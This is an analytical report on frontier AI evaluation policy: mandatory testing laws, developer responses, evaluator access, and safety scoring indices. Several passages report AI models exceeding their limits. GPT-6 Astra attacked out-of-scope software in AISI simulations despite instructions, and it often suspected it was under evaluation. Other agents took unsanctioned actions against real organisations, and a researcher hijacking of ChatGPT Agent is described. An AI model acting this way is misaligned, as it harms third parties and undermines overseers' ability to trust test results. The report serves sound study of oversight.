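Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports that Australia's proposed AI standards legislation would require frontier companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government rapidly of incidents. Officials argue that voluntary rules aren't enough, citing a case in which an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. Parliament hadn't passed the legislation when Mills wrote in November 2026.

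The audit that Illinois requires checks whether a company followed its framework, while an independent evaluator can test the model and may find a danger the framework doesn't cover. In the virology case, an Australian evaluator could run the missing test if the law let the evaluator choose the tests. Mills reports that Australia hasn't specified which methods would count, so the final rules could still let a company decide what the evaluator looks for.

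## How developers respond to requirements they did not write

Besides obeying or refusing a testing requirement it did not write, a developer can sign only the part it likes, press for easier terms, run a different test, publish the results late, or give outside testers only a few days. It can also change its plans because of what outsiders find. Each response affects whether the developer runs the tasks, reports the results and acts on them.

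### Refusing the Code, or signing part of it

The European Commission published the final Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and Meta announced eight days later that it wouldn't sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in a LinkedIn post reproduced by the law firm UGGC Avocats that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the rules, and said he shared their concern that overreach would hold back AI development in Europe.

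Kaplan didn't say which measures he meant. He had a reasonable case against the Code's requirement for outside evaluation, which Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention. The Code's list of risks would have been harder to object to, since the Act's recitals give similar examples.

Meta refused to sign, but the Act still requires it to run tests and, in vaguer terms, to report them. UGGC Avocats reported at the time that the Commission planned stricter checks on companies that did not sign. By refusing, Meta avoided promising to test for each of the four named risks, to send the AI Office a Model Report, and to keep a model off the market until it judges the risks acceptable.

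At the end of July 2025, xAI said it would sign only the Code's safety and security chapter. It complained that other parts of the Act and the Code harmed innovation, and called the copyright provisions overreach. The safety chapter contains the whole task list, so xAI accepted the same requirements for dangerous-capability testing as companies that signed the full Code. These include testing for manipulation, which xAI's own policy doesn't cover, according to METR's comparison of company policies. Outsiders can't easily check whether xAI has run those tests, because signatories don't have to publish their full Model Reports.

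### Bargaining over the time limit

In the US, the plan for testing models before release became weaker before Trump signed it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have been mandatory, and that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the order in the spring of 2026. A later draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a model. Trump abandoned that draft in May, and on 2 June he signed a voluntary version that limits access to 30 days.

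The investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, publicly defended the shorter period. He wrote that it would let American developers take part "without delaying new model releases", because they could fit the government's review alongside their other preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. He added that the limit was counted in calendar days and that the framework covered only models with a significant jump in cyber capabilities.

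The longest review under the American order is 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days. That is close to the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations. Ninety calendar days would have given officials about 64 working days. A month is enough to run an existing set of tests, but probably not to find out that the tests are unsuitable and build better ones.

Developers benefited from the shorter review, and three of them had known about the order for weeks, but Sacks's post doesn't show that they asked for the change. The shorter review also suited anyone in government who saw AI as a race, and Sacks argued that every day counts. A longer review would have improved the tests without giving the results more effect, since the signed order requires no public report and no change to a release.

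Bargaining can also make a requirement clearer, as it did with the audits in Illinois.

### Changing the test

Substituting a test is harder to spot than refusing to run it, because the developer still publishes a score, often under the original test's name. Outsiders wrote many of the tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, though no law specified them, and OpenAI documents several changes it made.

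Some changes made the tests harder or the grading more accurate. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols, from FutureHouse's ProtocolQA, into open-ended ones. Astra scored 41%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 54%. This was the only one of four tests of novice-level help on which it scored below the threshold. OpenAI set the 54% threshold by testing 19 scientists on the open-ended version; keeping one from the easier version would have made the result suspect. OpenAI also changed the grading of SEC-bench Pro, a public test of finding flaws in browser software, because the original grader couldn't reliably trace the cause of a flaw, and passed the improvement on to the benchmark's maintainer.

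OpenAI also shortened PostTrainBench, which measures how well a model can improve another model by training it further. Its "Lite" version used a selection of the original tasks and allowed five hours per attempt instead of ten. Less time probably lowers the score, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was below its High threshold in this domain. OpenAI relied on other tests as well, so the shorter limit may not have changed that conclusion, but it gives no ten-hour result for comparison.

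How refusals are scored can determine whether a model reaches a warning level. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, well below the 80% warning level, but it had refused many of the others or answered them only in part. OpenAI counts such answers as successes to get an upper bound on the model's ability, which raises the score to 90%. Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does, would give about 86%. On what appears to be the same set of virology questions, OpenAI reports 55.8% without an adjustment and 63.1% with one, while SecureBio's own run gave 57.8%. OpenAI chose the most cautious number here, but a requirement that named the test and not the scoring rule would let a developer choose the most convenient one.

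OpenAI was less cautious about chemical weapons. It assesses them in the same category as biological weapons, and all ten tests it lists for that category concern biology. OpenAI uses these tests as indicators for both kinds of weapon, arguing that biological threats could be more severe. But skill in virology is weak evidence about whether a model could help make a nerve agent. This matters little at the High level, because OpenAI already applies those safeguards to both kinds of weapon. However, OpenAI also used the biology tests to conclude that Astra was below Critical for the whole category. The EU Code names chemical weapons in its first domain, so OpenAI may have tested for them separately in the Model Report it must submit to the AI Office.

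The closest example of a developer treating a required item as inapplicable is OpenAI's position on manipulation. OpenAI signed a Code that requires it to assess manipulation, but it argues that testing a model before release is the wrong way to deal with much of the risk.

Dropping a test is less worrying if the developer runs it one last time and publishes the result. OpenAI retired two tests of expert-level biological design and introduced three new ones, but it still published Astra's scores on the old ones. Astra scored 0% on one and 11% on the other, far below the warning levels of 30% and 90%, so readers can see that OpenAI wasn't hiding a sudden rise in scores. OpenAI also explained what was wrong with the tests. In one, early versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test environment that each question had a single correct answer.

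In most of these cases OpenAI ran a modified version of the outside test and disclosed the changes, so critics can object to them. Whether a result calls for action depends on thresholds that OpenAI set itself, and it didn't treat any result as a reason to go beyond its existing biology safeguards.

### Publishing after the release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, and Google explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told critics that the model wasn't a frontier model. Each company relied on a label it had chosen itself. Both may have run their tests beforehand, but on release day outsiders couldn't tell what the tests had found or whether the results had influenced the decision to release.

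California's law now leaves less room for both explanations, because it defines a frontier model by computing power and requires developers to report by the time they release the model.

OpenAI published the Astra card on the day of release, 3 September 2026, but the card gives little detail on an important safety finding. It opens with the seven points OpenAI considers most important about the safety of the launch. One is that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the seven mentions that the UK's AISI had seen Astra leave its scope and attack other systems in simulations. OpenAI reports that finding much further down, without a figure for any earlier model. AISI supplied the comparison 25 days after the release, and Astra had behaved worse than Sol on AISI's test.

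Six days after the release, OpenAI also expanded its statement of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI recorded the change in a public log, which is much better than editing the card silently. Still, customers who decided whether to use the model before then had read a more reassuring version.

### What outside evaluators get to see

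Outside evaluators usually work with limited access and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish three depths of access:

- **Black-box:** evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning. They may get a version trained without refusals, or have the safety filters switched off.
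- **Grey-box:** they can also see some of the model's internal signals or the safety filters' responses, or train the model further on their own data.
- **White-box:** they can examine and change the model's internal workings.

Most evaluators get black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

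Developers have some good reasons for these limits. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and one that works for several companies could carry knowledge between them. Supervising the work takes staff time. A long evaluation can delay a release, and if the developer keeps improving the model meanwhile, the evaluators may test a version quite different from the one released. Charnock and colleagues think companies could reduce most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and appointing someone to coordinate the work.

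OpenAI's arrangements for Astra varied a great deal, as the table shows.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, with the model's reasoning visible for two |
| AISI | Behaviour and ease of monitoring | A limited period, too short to finish its planned tests of monitoring |
| SecureBio | Biology | Versions without refusals or safety filters, as well as protected versions |
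| Irregular | Cyber offence | Enough to run three sets of tests |
| Four private companies | Ways around the safeguards | A special interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request |

Irregular praised the depth of evaluation that OpenAI allowed. SecureBio's access let it avoid the refusals that had left gaps in some of its earlier results. The four private companies had a form of grey-box access because they could see how the filters responded.

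Apollo's work shows the limits of a short evaluation. It found little misbehaviour, but about half of Astra's samples at the highest effort setting contained references to possibly being under evaluation. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way. It also had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5, because it had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. OpenAI reported the results of these outside tests, but they were too uncertain to justify any action.

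Control over publication matters as much as time. The findings in the table all appear in a document that OpenAI wrote. AISI and Irregular also published their own accounts, which let readers see what OpenAI had left out. An evaluator that can't publish its own account depends on the developer's summary. The EU Code limits how long signatories can delay publishing an evaluator's findings after a release, but it doesn't settle what an evaluator may publish before the release.

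### Acting on what outsiders find

Developers act most readily when outsiders find an ordinary security flaw. In 2025, the US testing centre CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI combined two previously unknown flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

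OpenAI presents the work as an example of finding and fixing flaws, so by its own account the case passes all three tests. But it was an easy case, because nobody disputes that a company should repair such a flaw, and CAISI was testing a product already on sale, so the repair didn't delay a launch.

AISI's work on Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to act, because it concerned the model's own behaviour and AISI did it before release. AISI based the evaluation partly on real incidents, and it had recently had one of its own, when AI agents in a routine cyber test that summer took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out two of these actions. It also noted that the agents had live internet access without explicit instructions on how to use it, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. AISI has since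 changed the security of its test environment and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 also went beyond its instructions.

AISI simulated a similar situation for Astra. The model faced a difficult cyber challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. The test involved no real systems, and the safeguards that normally block cyber misuse were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

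OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when the card came out, so its higher figure may come from a later version of the test. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so it may behave differently when it believes the targets are real. AISI still thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

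There is no good evidence that the finding changed the release. OpenAI knew about it early enough to include it in the card, and launched Astra the same day. In the card, OpenAI justified releasing a model that was harder to monitor by citing its own alignment tests, which it said showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol.

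OpenAI relied on its own tests when their results differed from AISI's. Both sets of results may be right, since OpenAI replayed mostly ordinary work, while AISI put the model in a situation where it failed repeatedly and breaking the rules offered a way out. Socket, a software security company, accepts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's tests, but argues that they don't show it will respect its limits in every environment.

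At launch, OpenAI began monitoring Astra for signs that it was exceeding its instructions when customers used it with tools. The monitoring system can pause or end a conversation. But OpenAI modelled the system on monitoring it already used internally, so it would probably have added this safeguard without AISI's result. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar problem. AISI's finding may have made the company more alert to that problem, but press reports attribute the decision to internal tests.

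Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a second AISI result, from 1 December. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, AISI had planned to use the test for several months.

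OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI's report, so customers had the model before they could read the findings. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access. This reply reasonably addresses the fear that any customer could repeat the attack, but it doesn't show that the test led OpenAI to add those safeguards.

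### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators deeper access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Evaluators who stay for months could avoid the problems of Apollo's three-day visit. They could also check whether staff ran the tests the company reported. The idea has some precedent, since AISI had already tested frontier companies' internal monitoring systems by July.

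Since the pledges, the European Commission and California have begun working on possible terms for such arrangements. In October, AISI set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and explained how it would work with them.

A pledge to host evaluators doesn't by itself pass any of the three tests. Much depends on whether the evaluators choose their own tasks and can publish what they find. For example, Anthropic's redactions of its August risk report kept METR from communicating forecasts for future models. An embedded evaluator under similar terms might be unable to tell the public most of what it learns.

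### What the responses suggest about motives

Release dates probably explain more of this behaviour than anything else. Sacks defended the shorter American review because it wouldn't delay launches, and Charnock and colleagues describe delay as one of the drawbacks of longer testing. Companies have postponed models on their own judgement, but none of the outside findings described here demonstrably delayed one.

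Legal exposure also matters, though the safety rules may contribute less to it than Meta's refusal suggests. xAI accepted the entire safety chapter and objected strongly to the copyright provisions. Copyright holders can sue a company for past conduct, so a commitment about training data may look more expensive than one about future tests.

Cost is a plausible reason for shortening a benchmark or limiting an evaluator's visit. It can't always be decisive, because companies often undergo outside evaluations that no law requires, gaining expertise and credibility from them. Reputation also gives a company a reason to disclose bad news that others can publish. OpenAI may have reported AISI's finding out of candour, but omitting it would have looked much worse once AISI released its own account.

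Technical disagreement is the hardest motive to judge because a company can use it as an excuse. One check is whether a developer's changes to a test always make its model look safer. OpenAI's didn't, since counting refusals as successes made Astra look more capable of harm, though the shorter training test probably made it look less so. This mix suggests OpenAI changed many of the tests for genuine technical reasons. Nobody can check Meta's objections to the Code this way because Kaplan never said which measures went too far.

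## How adoption is measured

Outsiders rarely see a developer's test records, so they judge whether it follows a task list mainly from the documents it publishes. Several groups score those documents. The scores are easy to misread because some measure what a developer promised and others measure what it reported.

### One developer, three adoption rates

In a hypothetical example, an outside body lists ten dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. One developer tests for eight, publishes the results for six, and makes its release decision depend on two of the results.

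| Question | Items out of 10 | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer run the test? | 8 | 80% |
| Does it publish the result? | 6 | 60% |
| Does the result affect the release? | 2 | 20% |

All three figures are correct, so one article could report 80% adoption and another 20% without either getting a fact wrong.

An outsider couldn't calculate the 80%, because the developer published nothing about two of the eight tests it ran. Nor could an outsider distinguish this developer from one that ran only six tests and published all of them.

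The percentages also depend on who controls the list. If the developer did, it could raise its score on the first question to 100% by deleting the two items it never tested. A simple count also gives every item the same weight, so a missing test on pandemic pathogens lowers the score no more than a missing test on phishing emails.

### Scoring what frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. The researchers work with SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each of 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we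 may consider".

The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most. The table shows the five highest scores, the lowest score, and two summary figures, all from a 2026 revision of the study.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all twelve | Best score on every criterion, combined |
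|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 8% | 18% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 7% | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic's score of 34% means that the text of its policy falls well short of a standard that the researchers call aspirational, not that the company runs a third of the tests it should. The last column is more practical, since a company could reach three times the median score just by copying provisions that its competitors have already written.

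The criterion most relevant to who sets the list is whether third parties vet a developer's evaluation protocols or contribute to them. None of the twelve companies scored above 25% on it, the mark for a framework that shows some intention but gives few details. All of them scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and none scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that aren't yet on its list. Eight scored 10% or less on giving numerical capability thresholds. Scores varied much more on elicitation, where OpenAI scored 90% and five companies scored 0%.

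The ranking depends partly on the governance group. Without it, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, would drop from third to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The scores also depend on individual judgement. One researcher made the first pass through three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. That makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't show how much a separate team's scores would have differed. In the middle of the scale, the marks are 25%, 50% and 75%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving three of them up one of these steps would add just over a point to the total, which is the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every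 score, so readers can see where they disagree.

Scoring the text of a company's policy doesn't show whether the company follows it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. In August, xAI published a final framework without those thresholds, so someone who read only that version would have found no cyber threshold to compare the model with.

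A company may keep a commitment that is itself inadequate. The researchers acknowledge that a developer can earn full marks for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything.

Scores also go out of date. Anthropic earned 100% for specifying how often it would evaluate its models, but that score was based on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

### Grading companies as a whole

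The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents, press reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

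The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain. It then averages the six domain grades to get an overall score, on a scale where an A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0. The table also shows the grades for the two domains closest to this subject.

| | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
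|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade is more informative about task lists than the overall grade, because it concerns the tests companies ran on their current flagship models. Dangerous-capability evaluations are one of six indicators in that domain. If a reviewer weighted the six equally, these evaluations would make up less than 3% of the overall score. The rest of the score covers areas such as privacy, watermarks, military work and whistleblower protection. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there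 is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A developer could therefore run every test on a list and still lose marks for disagreeing with that statement.

Reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. One reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly, with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling far more capable systems. None got more than a D+ in this domain, and six failed.

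Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 is 0.02 below the usual value of a C+, and it is still listed as a C+ in one place in the index's results section. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely they agreed. The reviewers' comments do show some disagreement about whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation.

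The two scoring exercises provide a rough check on each other. The index uses SaferAI's indicators for its frameworks domain and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but different people do the grading. Both exercises rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second, and xAI below Meta and Google DeepMind. They differ on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which Stelling and colleagues scored only one point apart. The similarity in rankings is encouraging, but it would be more so if the two groups had gathered their evidence separately. The scores themselves look very different, with one group giving Anthropic's framework a B- and the other giving it 34%.

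Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode. The best support for this is the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Four of the eight companies graded in the previous edition also received lower grades this time, and one received a higher grade, but this is weaker support because the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer.

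Mistral, which came last, said the index's framework doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The index grades companies partly on preventing users from removing safeguards, which is hard for Mistral because users can download and modify its models. But a company can still test open models and publish the results.

### Counting the Seoul frameworks

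Checking whether companies published the frameworks they promised in Seoul is much simpler. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai). The remaining two signatories appear on neither list.

METR keeps the list of published frameworks and compares their contents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but does not score them. The Future of Life Institute includes the Seoul commitments among its 37 indicators.

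A count of published frameworks is hard to dispute, but it counts Cohere and Anthropic as equally compliant even though they scored 8% and 34% respectively. A company could also publish a framework, run none of the evaluations in it, and still count towards the 60%.

Someone also has to keep such records current. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two sites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, that tracked companies' safety practices and claims in detail. According to the Future of Life Institute, both were last updated in September 2025, before the events of 2026 that would test whether the companies meant what they said.

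### Checking how results are reported

Companies that publish their results can still leave out what a reader needs to interpret them. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its questions fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which capability and threat model the test concerns, what result would show that the capability is present or absent, and a sample question.
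- **Test construction:** how many questions there are, what type they are, and who or what grades the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get its best performance.
- **Model performance:** typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** which people the model was compared with and how they did, or why there was no such comparison.
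- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes, what evidence would prove it wrong, what it expects from future models, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

A reader scores a system card by checking, for each evaluation, whether they can answer the questions from the card. They can apply the last group of questions once, to the whole card. There are 23 questions in all for an evaluation that has a human baseline and was graded by people or another model.

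OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra would earn some of these points for its virology test because it gives the number of questions, a warning score and a comparison with trained virologists. That doesn't show that OpenAI adopted STREAM. Before the standard existed, OpenAI disclosed in its report on o3 that it had switched ProtocolQA to open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues cite this switch as a change that can improve a test but needs proper documentation.

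STREAM drew on advice from 23 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, but advising on a standard doesn't commit anyone to using it. Better evidence of adoption would be a developer's statement that it follows STREAM, or a system card that uses STREAM's three-page template.

STREAM measures only the quality of the report, so a developer could get a high score by perfectly describing a saturated benchmark. Its interpretation questions come closest to showing whether results affect decisions. If a model card says that staff had two days to consider the biology results before release, readers can reasonably doubt that a bad result would have changed much.

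### Candour and secrecy

Scoring companies on what they publish can penalise those that publish more. In the AI Safety Index, OpenAI was the only company that explained how its outside testing related to its internal use of models. It disclosed that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers criticised this, and the index now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before such use begins. Competitors that did not disclose this information did not receive that recommendation, although they may have done the same.

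The penalty was probably small, since the index still ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment and gives failing grades to companies that disclose almost nothing. Scoring frameworks on their wording creates a different problem, because a company that honestly says it "may" run a test scores lower than one that says it "will" and then doesn't. California's law instead gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, because they can be fined for breaking them.

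STREAM is better at rewarding candour because it gives developers credit for disclosing a result whether or not the result is reassuring. It also allows a developer to leave dangerous details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues designed this option for information that could help an attacker, but it could work for trade secrets too.

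All of these scores would become less reliable if companies published less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what they report. A fall in a company's score could therefore mean that it is testing less, or only that it is publishing less about its tests.

Auditors with access to test records could tell the difference. In the invented example, they could find the two unpublished tests and confirm the 80%. Whether the public would learn of it depends on what the auditors may publish. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

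### Showing that a list caused a test

Even complete records of a developer's tests wouldn't show that a list influenced them, because the developer might have run the same tests anyway. Suppose the invented developer was already running five of its eight tests before the outside body issued its list of ten. The list can then have caused at most three of the tests, or 30% of those listed, even though adoption is 80%.

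Harmful manipulation shows how hard it is to tell whether a list influenced a developer. The EU's Code of Practice named it as a required risk in July 2025, and two months later Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework, which covers manipulation. A Google team had already tested Gemini models for persuasion in 2024, so the Code can't have been the original reason for testing. The timing suggests that the Code had some influence, perhaps by encouraging the company to set a formal threshold, but Google DeepMind may have been planning one already.

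Comparing companies that signed the Code with those that did not helps only a little in judging whether signing matters. Meta refused to sign, and the Future of Life Institute found that Meta's evaluations left out manipulation, as would be expected if signing mattered. But OpenAI signed, and its public framework still sets no threshold for manipulation.

The evidence would be stronger if a developer added a test it had never run before soon after a requirement appeared, and similar companies outside the requirement did not add it. Researchers could look for this by comparing companies just above and just below a legal cut-off, such as California's $500 million revenue line, but there are so few frontier developers that they would have a handful of cases at best.

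Researchers can also check whether companies keep testing after a requirement ends. After President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting order in January 2025, companies kept testing whether their models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The duty to report therefore wasn't their only reason for testing, although by then many had also made safety commitments at the Seoul summit.

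The most direct evidence of adoption would come from a company's internal records. For example, a dated plan might omit a test, an employee might later write that the company needs the test to satisfy a regulator, and the next model's records might show that staff ran it. To show that the result also affected a release, an investigator would look for a rule written before the test, a score that triggered it, and a decision that disadvantaged the company and that staff justified by citing the rule. Embedded evaluators, auditors and courts could obtain such records, but system cards rarely contain them.

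## Who has the standing to set the list

A developer could score 100% for adopting a list that omits the worst dangers or whose writers had no right to impose it, so judging the people who set the list requires other tests.

Political scientists call the right to make rules for other people legitimacy. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2012) discusses three sources of it. Input legitimacy comes from public participation, as when voters elect a legislature. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work for the people. Scholars of the EU had mostly studied those two, and Schmidt argues that they should also examine the process in between. She judges this "throughput" legitimacy by whether the process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

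Input legitimacy for a task list requires a public mandate. Throughput legitimacy requires independence from the developers, an open procedure and a way to contest the list. Output legitimacy depends on whether the tests find dangerous capabilities and lead somebody to act. Expertise also matters, mainly because a body without it will struggle to get good results.

| | Expertise | Independence from developers | Public mandate | Openness | Ways to contest the list | Results so far |
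|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Very high on their own models | None | None | Public frameworks, many private tests | Persuading the company | OpenAI restricted Astra under its own threshold |
| Outside experts | High in their specialities | Varies with funding and access | None | Published methods, often private questions | Publishing a critique or a rival test | Developers use many of their tests |
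| Testing institutes | High | Public money, but they need developers' consent | Indirect, through ministers or the president | AISI publishes much, CAISSI less | Political pressure | Important findings, no release demonstrably delayed |
| Security agencies | High in cyber offence | High | Indirect, through the president | Very low | No formal route | Unknown |
| European Union | Growing | High, though developers commented on the Code | Elected parliament and member governments | Public law and Code, private Model Reports | Consultation and courts | Too early to judge |
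| State legislatures | Limited | High, apart from lobbying | Direct election | Public bills and votes | Lobbying, courts and elections | Too early to judge |

No single body does well on every test of standing, but the work can be divided. A body with a public mandate should decide whether chemical weapons belong on the list and how much added risk people should accept, and chemists should write the chemistry questions.

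The US testing centre, CAISSI, has tried dividing the work this way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI developed the test in partnership with CAISSI. Scale's head of policy said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

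The people who write the questions have some influence over policy. Scale found that models often rated the seriousness of a question differently from its experts, so a different panel of experts might have produced a different assessment of the danger.

### Knowing the model and judging it

Developers' best claim to set the list is that they know their models. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives them primary responsibility for evaluation for this reason. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some developers also say they can get better performance from a model in testing, for example by writing better prompts. This matters because poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

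The obvious objection to developers setting the list is that they lose money if their tests show that a model is too dangerous to release. The sociotechnical paper gave companies that build applications the main responsibility for risks from how people use a model, and gave outsiders the main responsibility for wider effects on society. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, were suspicious of this division and thought it could look like an attempt to spare the laboratories the consequences of their models. However, the sociotechnical paper accepted that there were good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities too.

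Developers' knowledge is a good reason to make them share prompts, tools and staff time with outside testers. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide which score should cause alarm, because that decision depends on how much risk other people should bear.

### Independent institutes with political masters

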